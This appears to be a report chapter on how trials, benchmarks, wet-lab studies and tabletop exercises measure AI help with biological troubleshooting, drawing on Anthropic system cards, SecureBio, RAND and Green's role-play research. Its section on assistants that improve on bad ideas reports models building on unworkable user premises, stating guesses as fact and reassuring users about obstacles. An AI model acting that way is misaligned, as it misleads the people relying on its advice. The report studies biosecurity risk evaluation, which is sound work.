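Anthropic reports that the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than an internet-only group of six, but nobody wrote a complete one. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two participants' protocols had at least four. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would count as a notable capability, so the result fell well short.

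Some accounts of this trial give average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, but neither figure appears in the text of the card. *Section 2*, a summary of that part of the card, gives averages ranging from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for the model working alone. The comparison includes an older control group from the Opus 4.5 trial, so the 0.27 and the 0.37 may belong to different groups. Until someone confirms this, the 0.64 and 0.37 figures are best left out of any calculation of uplift.

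The comparisons between models are also rough. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, but differences in participants and conditions are a more likely explanation than a decline in the model. For example, the Opus 4.5 groups could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three days. With ten or twelve people in a group, one or two weak participants can shift the average noticeably.

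The model did about as well alone as it did with a biologist using it, which supports the worry that a plan's score may reflect the model's ability more than the ability of the person who submits it.

For studying troubleshooting, the number of critical failures is more useful than a total score because it is roughly the number of faults someone would have to find and fix. As an invented example, suppose a team has an 80% chance of correcting each fault before it gives up. It would correct all the faults 21% of the time if the plan had seven, and 41% of the time if it had four. If an assistant left the plan with seven faults but raised the chance of correcting each one to 90%, the team would succeed 48% of the time. In this example, help with recovery raises the success rate slightly more than starting with three fewer faults does, and a team with both advantages would succeed 66% of the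 time.

In a real project, one fault might hide another, and the team might understand some faults but lack the skill to correct them. Anthropic stresses that even experts would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out. But the threshold of 1.8 only makes sense if someone might correct the remaining errors, because a protocol with one critical failure works no better than one with six. The trial doesn't test whether people can make those corrections.

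### Assistants that improve on a bad idea

Anthropic ran a second trial with Mythos Preview, in which ten biologists had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological attack. The trial had no internet-only group, so the graders had to judge how much of each plan was due to the model. They concluded that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and that the results were similar to those for earlier models.

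Several graders independently noticed that when a participant suggested an idea that could not work, the model sometimes elaborated on it without questioning the premise. The plan then grew longer and more detailed but still could not work.

More than a dozen experts who probed the same model in separate sessions had similar complaints. They said that it proposed complicated solutions over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and tended to build on flawed assumptions instead of challenging them. One said that some of its technical suggestions would guarantee failure. Still, the median expert thought that it saved meaningful time, and most managed to develop a plan with it that they thought had only narrow gaps. Several felt that the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about, though one of them suggested that this was because people find it harder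 to spot mistakes outside their own field.

This affects how an exercise should treat a wrong first diagnosis. The players with the sour beer lost a batch after telling their chatbot something false that it didn't question. A planning trial can detect this kind of unquestioned error in a finished plan, but it can't show how many attempts would fail because of it, or whether a second failure would make the user doubt the explanation.

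The later Claude Mythos 5.1 had some of the same problems. According to Anthropic's system card, the model gave optimistic initial plans and reassured users that practical obstacles weren't an issue, but readily revised its plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward. Reviewers also found that some of its figures were guesses.

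A novice who can't see what is wrong with a plan can still challenge the model by reporting that a step failed, so these remarks don't necessarily show that the model would be of little use to novices. If the model revises its advice as readily after such a report as after an expert's objection, novices would recover from more of its errors than a planning trial suggests. They would mostly use up attempts if it instead replaced one confident guess with another. An exercise could distinguish these possibilities fairly easily by giving every team the same wrong advice at the start and then announcing the failure.

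Unlike some other testers, Anthropic's own science fellows, who were new to this testing, said that Mythos 5.1 pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones. They also said that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that drew out useful information. Their plans were only marginally feasible, with significant gaps. It's hard to tell whether the model had improved or the fellows asked different things of it. Testers mostly used an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic notes that this may have made its faults more pronounced.

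The same card describes what Anthropic calls a tabletop exercise, which it ran with the firm Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two pairs had an expert in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist.

The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from experts. The best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic interpret these results to mean that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, while the experts kept a small advantage because they could spot technical subtleties and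 suggest alternatives. In one case, experts noticed a trade-off that the model hadn't mentioned.

Troubleshooting requires a skill close to noticing what the assistant has missed, so the experts' advantage might have been larger if something had gone wrong halfway through. Anthropic's description mentions no such setback, and the teams produced plans, so the event was closer to a planning trial than to the exercises discussed here. It also had no teams without AI. The participants believed they needed the model, but that is weak evidence of uplift because some of the RAND players badly misjudged their own uplift.

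### What Anthropic does with the results

Companies use planning trials to help decide how to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the procedure at that time. Specialist teams tested several versions of the model and wrote a report, which another internal team criticised. The chief executive and the official responsible for the company's scaling policy then chose the level of protection. The evidence included planning trials, automated tests and interviews in which experts probed the model.

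Anthropic adds protections before it has proof of danger. Its *System card* (2025) explains that it applied a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require it. This is a sensible way to use small trials, since a trial with eight to ten people can rarely show that a model is safe, and a rule that required clear evidence of harm would let most models through.

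Anthropic's more recent cards use two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, so it filters dangerous requests and restricts who can get an exemption. It used the trials with Mythos Preview mainly in deciding that the model had not reached CB-2.

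Anthropic again judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had not crossed the second threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and kept the extra restrictions on biological research that it had introduced for Mythos 5.

One of Anthropic's reasons for the Mythos 5.1 decision was that the model makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. This is a convincing argument about plans, but whether it holds for projects depends on the mistake. Some errors that only a specialist would notice on paper become obvious when a step fails, while others stay hidden and ruin everything that follows. How reassuring the argument is depends on the share of each kind, which neither planning trials nor expert interviews measure. Question-and-answer tests don't measure it either, although Anthropic reports that within a year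 Claude went from trailing experts to comfortably beating them on one about troubleshooting in virology.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably had not crossed the second threshold, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The decision relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. One of those three gave the model the lowest possible score for uplift, while the other two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. Replacing one person on a panel that small could change the overall impression.

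The reviewers asked Anthropic to expand its human-run evaluations and let independent assessors see the unpublished data. They also asked for new automated tests, because human studies may be too slow to keep up with model releases. All three requests seem reasonable, but a troubleshooting exercise would be among the slowest human studies to run. Mythos 5.1 already has a successor (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*), so the results of an exercise on it would now apply to an older model.

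The trials in these cards are all smaller than the study in which Amazon tested its Threshold Exceedance Criteria, and none has that study's fixed decision rule. But they include a count of how many separate errors had to be fixed for each plan to succeed, which the Amazon study lacked. A company could extend such a trial by a day, tell each participant which part of the protocol had failed first, and see how many of the remaining errors they could find.

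### Exercises that begin after the attack

The best-known exercises on AI and biological weapons cast their players as defenders rather than attackers. In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference ran a tabletop in which an extremist group had used AI to engineer a pandemic. The scenario's toll was more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths (O'Prey and Teran, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). The players were senior figures from governments, industry, universities and think tanks (NTI, 2025).

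Such an exercise can show where a response would break down. Players may discover that nobody has the authority to make a decision, or that two governments expect each other to act first. NTI argues that existing institutions such as the Biological Weapons Convention lack the means and agility to deal with AI-related risks. Watching officials try to use those institutions in an exercise is a reasonable way to look for evidence of this.

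The Munich exercise can't show whether the extremists could have made the weapon, because the organisers decided that in advance. The players would have received the same briefing, and could have said the same things, whether AI made no difference to a group's chance of success or multiplied it by ten, so the result isn't evidence of how much AI helps.

A crisis-response exercise starts near the end of Righetti's chain from capability to expected deaths. It might improve an estimate of how many people would die once an epidemic had begun, since that depends on how well governments respond. The scenario determines in advance the earlier factors, such as how many people could do the laboratory work, and everything in the troubleshooting loop. Its extremists have already noticed and corrected every failure that mattered, and participants don't need to know how.

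RAND reported in April 2026 on ten crisis-response exercises with 119 participants. Ten groups give a much better idea than one of how people typically react, but if every exercise starts with the weapon already in existence, running more of them doesn't help estimate how likely it was to exist.

Players may also remember the premise as a finding. After spending an afternoon responding to 60 million imaginary deaths, they may leave with a higher estimate of the danger, although the exercise gave them no new reason for it. Organisers could check this by asking for an estimate before and after play. They could also start the story earlier, with a group whose second attempt has just failed, and have one team play the group and another play the officials who might notice it. The attackers might then give up before the officials had anything to respond to, which would be a useful result.

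## What do tests and laboratory trials show about AI help with troubleshooting?

The best AI models now outscore every expert who has taken the same written test on laboratory problems. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. When people answer questions at a computer, AI improves their scores a lot, but the scores remain low.

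### Models tested alone

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, with a focus on experiments that have gone wrong. Some questions include images. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, chose methods that could be used for harm as well as research, but left out overtly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers must identify all the true ones. The main score gives no partial credit.

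Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. They averaged 22%, partly because the marking is strict. As a rough illustration, suppose every question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. Their expected score is then $q^5$, the chance of judging all five correctly. Increasing $q$ from 74% to 88% would raise the score from 22% to 53%, so a moderate difference in judgement can more than double it.

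In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 52%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the test and higher than any expert's. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had beaten all the experts. About a year before the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of them on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models.

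Many experts answered only part of the test, so an individual's score can be based on few questions. OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content, and the model refused none of the questions, so the public version might give less help. On a related SecureBio test about dangerous pathogens, one older model refused more than 90% of the questions. SecureBio also calculates scores for the answered questions alone, which can mislead if those questions are easier.

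The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers open-ended troubleshooting questions, which require a written answer instead of a choice from a list. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts in relative terms. The experts averaged 44% on the biology questions, so this works out to roughly 83% for the best models. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every leading model the institute tested could do so. Other AI models graded the answers, and the institute says it is still checking how well they grade.

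The institute also tests models with photographs and the kind of text a novice might write when asking for help. These questions are closer to real troubleshooting than questions in technical language. Experts averaged between 42% and 64% on three sets of them. Until recently, models gave far worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would have given, but in mid-2025 they beat the experts for the first time.

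### Less convenient questions

Models do worse when they have to find more of the information themselves. *LABBench2* (2026), a new version of an older set of biology tests, requires models to write their own answers and often to find or read a document first. Their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original version, depending on the model. Some of that drop may come from harder questions rather than the more realistic format.

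*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests reasoning about laboratory procedures. Models were relatively good at working out what a set of results implied, but worse at questions that required an expert's sense of which explanation was most likely or which approach was best. This weakness may partly explain their difficulty with troubleshooting. A person who can make only two more batches of beer needs to know which cause to test first, so a list of ten plausible causes doesn't help much.

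Most written questions also include the decisive observation. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) instead puts AI agents in simulated laboratories, where they can request experiments and receive results. On 33 tasks whose starting material lacked the decisive data, two models that were allowed no experiments passed none. With the normal allowance, at least one of the agents tested passed 28 of the tasks, but one of those two models passed only six. The score of zero is unsurprising given how the researchers chose the tasks. But the score of six suggests that access to experiments is of limited use to a model that can't identify the right one to run.

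The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in a 2025 study of AI agents that operated a specialised microscope. How well the agents answered questions about the subject did not reliably predict how well they did the laboratory work.

### People using models at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had access to several leading models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 had a technical background and could program, and most of them did one longer computer-based task, either with or without AI. This study is separate from the Tsinghua project on attacker profiles.

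After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) seems to be a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, rather than a ratio of accuracy. The effect is still very large for a few hours with a chatbot, although people with AI got about five answers in six wrong.

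On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while the experts scored 22%. In the five-statement illustration, the novices' improvement is like going from 55% accuracy on each statement, barely better than a coin toss, to 77%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question, so the comparison doesn't mean that AI gave novices a virologist's expertise.

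The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while a model alone scored 49%. On another set of biology questions, the scores were 42% and 61%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But that result is less reliable because a few participants found some of the questions posted online.

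Someone using a model can do worse than the model alone if they don't simply paste in the question and copy the answer, and many participants didn't. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. A novice who checks an answer without understanding the subject can easily replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

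That finding probably doesn't carry over to a failing project. The test questions included all the necessary information, so the person had nothing to add. In a laboratory or a kitchen, the user can observe things that the model has no information about. To troubleshoot well, the user has to accept the model's knowledge but still question its account of what happened, which is harder than either trusting the model or ignoring it.

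Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When people said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it. So AI made certainty slightly more informative, but if diagnosing problems is like answering these questions, someone with AI who acted on every diagnosis they felt sure of would still be wrong more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues also used AI to analyse what participants wrote, and estimated that access to the models raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points. The interval runs from 6 to 67 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help. If the estimate is roughly right, people may undervalue the help most relevant to troubleshooting.

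AI brought no clear benefit on one long task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone had received the key published paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned the task from finding information into interpreting it. That would be an important limit on AI's help with troubleshooting, because a person with a failed step often has the instructions already and needs to work out what went wrong. But the result is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

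### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble a demanding procedure in virology. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post on them.

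The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rates for single tasks below are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Median attempts to succeed (internet, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic measuring skill | 78% | 82% | 8, 5 |
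| Careful handling over several weeks (core) | 55% | 69% | 4, 3 |
| Design and assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 2, 2 |
| Production (core) | 12% | 18% | 2, 2 |
| Final measurement | 7% | 10% | 2, 2 |

None of the differences in success rates was statistically significant among all participants, but the gain in the handling task was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

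The trial was large for this field but still too small, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also overestimated the internet group, expecting 12% to finish. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The 95% interval for the main result ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

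To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated a 1.4-fold uplift for a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data. A modest benefit is most likely, and the interval makes a fivefold uplift from these models unlikely, though AI could also slightly hinder people on these tasks.

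The uplift from AI doesn't seem to have compounded across tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three, but the same statistical model estimates the uplift for the core tasks together at 1.3-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that most people in both groups didn't complete the design task, and AI didn't help with it.

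### Did AI help people recover from failures?

The number of attempts is the trial's closest proxy for troubleshooting. In the handling task, the median was three attempts with AI and four without, and people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. In the measuring task, the median was five attempts with AI and eight without. These figures appear to cover only people who eventually succeeded, and more people succeeded with AI, so the benefit could be slightly larger than it looks.

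The three harder tasks show a different pattern. Participants could try as often as they liked, but most never succeeded, and those who did typically needed only two attempts. This looks more like a mistaken belief spoiling every attempt until someone corrects it than like each attempt having the same chance of success. Another possible explanation is that participants ran out of time. Some attempts took days, the last task opened late in the study, and many participants never got far enough to have a failure to diagnose.

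At 21 of the 22 recorded steps in the four later tasks, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by the team that ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend. The 21 steps aren't independent evidence, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a good start by a few people raises the count at every later step. AI does seem to have helped people get started, which matters if beginners tend to give up before their first real attempt.

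In the design task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate. The models often gave wrong details, and novices were not well equipped to notice. If each request had cost money, making one sooner without making it more accurate would have been poor value.

These results also complicate the dispute over tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected the handling task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where AI seemed to help most. AI helped least with the design task, which depended heavily on correct information. If manual skill were the main barrier, one would expect AI to help more with design than with handling. With only five tasks, this pattern could be a coincidence, and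 newer or more specialised models may not get details wrong as the tested models did.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the study, participants who had AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading even a very good description of it.

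### Ten people and two attempts

The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, is much smaller, but it separates first attempts from second ones. Its AI group and its internet group each had five employees with no laboratory experience. Three people in the AI group completed a three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one in the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

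Everyone who failed could try once more. In the AI group, one of the two people who had failed succeeded on the second try. In the internet group, two of four did, according to the results table. (The figure in the paper's text is one, but only two fits the paper's final total.) Half of those who failed in each group therefore recovered, and the final scores were four out of five with AI and three out of five without it. In these tiny samples, AI appeared to help people get a task right the first time but not recover from failure.

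This pilot provides very little evidence about whether AI helps people recover from problems, because participants who got stuck also received brief guidance from an expert. That guidance would have been available to both groups and could easily have hidden any contribution from the chatbot. Giving it was a reasonable way to keep volunteers moving through a pilot, but a trial about troubleshooting would have to withhold it, because the trial's purpose is to measure how people get unstuck.

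Seven people in the pilot completed every visible step, but a final laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for only five of them. The other two, one from each group, had apparently failed without an obvious sign, which no written question can test. A chatbot couldn't have helped them recover, since they didn't know they had a failure to report.

The Los Alamos researchers found the task too easy to reveal much, and suggest creating obstacles that are hard to diagnose without AI, for example by mislabelling a sample. This would be a laboratory version of the fault sheet, with the experiment itself determining the outcome instead of an adjudicator. They also propose, as a rule of thumb, that the AI group should have about 100 people if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. The 100 people seem meant to stand in for the attacker's many attempts. But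 beginners making their first mistakes are a poor substitute for one person who has learned from many earlier failures.

### The UK institute's laboratory findings

The UK AI Security Institute gives a more favourable account of physical work. It reports that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It also says that its troubleshooting results translate into meaningful help in practice.

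The report gives no success rates for these studies and no comparison with people who lacked AI, so we can't calculate an uplift. It does give an uplift for a planning trial, in which novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. The link between AI use and success is also ambiguous, because keen and patient people will probably ask more questions and would be more likely to succeed anyway, and people who give up early stop asking.

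Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in their handling task and didn't find a clear one. Their estimate is in the same direction as the UK result and its interval is wide, so the two findings don't really conflict. The institute says it hopes to publish more of this research, which would be useful, especially if the figures include the number of attempts.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from who asks the question. Experts wrote the Virology Capabilities Test in technical language that a novice may not know. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also fail to recognise incomplete answers and don't know what to ask next. The UK institute's photograph questions imitate how a novice asks, but they can't reproduce a novice's mistake of asking about the wrong part of the project, such as the yeast when the fault is in the hose.

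AI help also depends on what the model can see of the work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, even though the models could interpret images. People who uploaded more images weren't noticeably more successful, so images alone don't seem to be enough. Perhaps people photographed the wrong things, or needed advice on something a photograph wouldn't show, such as how they had moved their hands during an earlier step.

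A high test score and a disappointing trial result can both be accurate, because even excellent advice helps only if users notice a failure, describe it well and carry out the remedy correctly. In an invented example, an assistant raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 40% to 80% when the user has noticed the failure and described it properly. If novices notice 60% of their failures, describe half of those well enough, and carry out 60% of the remedies correctly, the share of failures they fix rises from about 7% to 14%. That share still doubles, but a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would fail to detect a seven-point difference more than half the time.

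A task's difficulty affects how easily a trial can detect AI help. Three of five people could finish one Los Alamos task without AI, which left little room for improvement. Hong and colleagues' core tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed them, whatever tools they had. The handling task, which 55% of the internet group completed, came closest to showing a clear benefit. Because trials are best able to detect help on tasks of medium difficulty, these results don't show that AI helps only with those tasks.

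The laboratory results come from older AI models. Los Alamos used o1, and Hong and colleagues' participants had models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added in August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. No wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published.

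There also seems to be no published randomised trial of how AI affects experts' troubleshooting in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI systems worked successfully with trained researchers, and they suggest that expertise may explain why their own results differed. That is plausible, because an expert can describe a failure precisely and reject bad advice. But experts also need less help, and a demonstration doesn't show what they would have achieved alone. A group that includes a trained biologist might therefore gain less from AI than novices do because it already knows more, or it might gain more because, unlike novices, it can get the model to perform as well in laboratory work as it does on tests.

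## Do exercise results predict real outcomes?

AI models that do well on written tests have been much less useful to novices in a laboratory, so the results of a tabletop exercise might not carry over to real projects either. Predictive validity is the degree to which a study's results forecast what happens outside it. Organisers of a troubleshooting exercise might hope to forecast whether people will carry on, ask for help, switch to another project or stop after a failure, and whether the remedy they choose will work. An exercise may help forecast these decisions, but it can't show whether a remedy physically works, because the adjudicators decide that outcome.

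Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, made a similar distinction for military games. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), he describes games in which players form a command staff and communicate over a network. The players really do pass messages and give orders, so he thinks analysts can treat what they learn about that process like data from an experiment. But umpires or computers invent the battles, so he says analysts must treat information about those differently. In a troubleshooting exercise, the beer is imaginary, but people really do misread evidence, argue and trust a chatbot.

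### How the adjudicators can create the uplift

Suppose many teams face the sour beer from the brewing exercise, half with a chatbot and half with only a search engine, and each team can try only one remedy. The chatbot tends to recommend cleaning, so 60% of its teams soak the equipment in hot soapy water, 20% buy a new hose and 20% buy new yeast. Of the search-engine teams, 20% soak the equipment, 40% buy a hose and 40% buy yeast. According to the fault sheet, a new hose always works and new yeast never does. The sheet doesn't cover soaking, so the adjudicators have to estimate how often it would work.

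| Adjudicators' estimate for soaking | Teams that recover with AI | Teams that recover without AI | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 44% | −12 points |
| 40% | 44% | 48% | −4 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| 80% | 68% | 56% | +12 points |

The players do the same things in every row, but the chatbot seems to do harm if soaking rarely works and to help if it usually does. In the earlier example, one adjudicator estimated 20% and the other 40%. Either estimate would make the chatbot look harmful, and both adjudicators could be wrong.

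More generally, if $f_a$ is the share of AI teams that choose remedy $a$, $g_a$ the share of the other teams that choose it, and $s_a$ the assumed chance that it works, the measured uplift is

$$U = \sum_a (f_a - g_a)\,s_a$$

The players determine $f$ and $g$, and the adjudicators determine $s$. Recruiting more teams gives better estimates of $f$ and $g$ but does not improve $s$, so a study with 500 teams could report a precise uplift with the wrong sign. Random mistakes in the adjudicators' rulings tend to make a real effect look smaller, but if the adjudicators are wrong about one popular remedy, the effect can appear reversed.

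Over several rounds, the adjudicators' beliefs also affect what the players do. A team told that soaking failed will look for another cause, while a team told that it worked will move on. By the third round, $f$ and $g$ depend partly on the first round's rulings.

A complete fault sheet makes rulings consistent, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because someone had to decide what to write on it. Rubel calls games that follow fixed rules "rigidly assessed" and thinks their outcomes can be meaningful if the rules represent reality well. He gives less weight to the outcomes of "freely assessed" games, where umpires sometimes decide what situation they need next and then work out what must have happened to produce it. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, similarly complains that adjudicators often work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes steer a game where they want it to go.

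Rubel gives an example from the Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000. The organisers wanted to study fast decisions by military commanders, and a small group of experts played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, this group made quick, aggressive decisions, which allowed the commanders to strike first and win easily. The organisers concluded that networked, rapid command was very valuable. Rubel thinks the leadership's behaviour was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

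Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing the players' choices separately from the rulings, along with the estimate at which the conclusion changes (50% in the brewing example). If every adjudicator thinks soaking works less than 40% of the time, the conclusion at least doesn't depend on which of them the organisers ask. For a harmless task, organisers can also soak twenty dirty hoses and see how often it works. They can't responsibly test a step in a weapons project this way, although that is where an answer would matter most.

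Luck with dice is another problem. Rubel describes a classroom game in which a small fleet beat a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, a run with odds of about three in ten thousand. A frustrated student protested that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". A troubleshooting exercise can avoid some of this luck. If a remedy has a 30% chance of working, the facilitator can still roll to decide what happens next, but the analysts can credit the team with 0.3 of a success whatever the roll. This removes luck from that round's score, but the roll still affects later play.

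### Can role-play forecast decisions?

The main evidence that exercise results can predict real outcomes comes from studies of pay disputes, business negotiations and similar conflicts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of forecasting what the parties in six real conflicts had decided. In the first, unaided judgement, people read a description and picked the most likely outcome. In the second, experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, made the forecasts. In the third, role-play, each participant read one role and then the description, met the other players and acted out the conflict until the group reached a decision or ran out of time. Most role-players were students.

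Everyone chose from the same list of decisions for each conflict. Green took care that participants wouldn't recognise the cases, and asked whether they had.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Deal between a manufacturer and a retailer | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
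| Investment in new steel plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company's policy on a disputed product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The role-plays were the most accurate method on average and in five of the six conflicts, although they were right less than a third of the time in the conflict involving the artists. Unaided judgement was barely better than chance. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), a follow-up with eight conflicts, found that role-plays were right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for unaided students. Five of the eight conflicts came from earlier research, so the follow-up was only partly a new test.

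Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a cheaper method, in which forecasters list similar past cases in a structured way and see how they ended. Forecasts made this way were right 45% of the time. Green also found that expertise didn't appear to affect accuracy, though experts had expected it to. In the steel case, Green gave the leading roles in eight groups to natural leaders and people good with numbers. Five of those groups were right, compared with five of the other nine.

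In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong examines reviewers' criticisms of Green's first study. He accepts that more than six situations would be better, but calculates that if role-play and game theory were equally accurate, role-play would win so consistently only about 3% of the time. He also raises the possibility that participants behaved as the researchers hoped, but argues that people in experiments mostly try to look good, which should have motivated the game theorists more, since they gave their names. He welcomes the differences in procedure between sessions because they show that the result doesn't depend on running the sessions in one particular way.

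He also checked whether Green had picked conflicts that were especially hard to judge without help. Role-play reduced error by about the same amount for the three easiest conflicts (48%) as for the three hardest (50%). The check is fair, but it can't rule out much with only three conflicts in each group.

Armstrong was not a neutral referee, because he and his colleagues had supplied four of the six conflicts and 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts. He also told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive objections. Armstrong says a replication by someone who expected game theory to do better would be useful. The differences are too large to dismiss, but the evidence for them comes mostly from two researchers who shared cases and methods.

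A role-play can also be useful when its most common outcome is wrong. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties in which the parties cancelled the contract. Unaided judges gave this a 12% chance, while 42% of role-plays ended that way. Anyone who had seen the role-plays would have had more reason to prepare for a cancellation, even though agreement still looked more likely.

A correct prediction only helps if people believe it. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played the managers of rival generators in a new market. The behaviour in the role-play was so different from what the executives expected that they ignored it. According to one of the company's managers, the role-play had correctly predicted what happened.

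### From pay disputes to failed experiments

Green's results offer some support for using exercises to forecast whether a team will buy new yeast, because a role-played dispute can produce the kind of event the researcher wants to forecast, such as an agreement on a pay rise. The results offer no support for using exercises to forecast whether the new yeast will help, because four players who agree that the yeast is to blame have only given an opinion.

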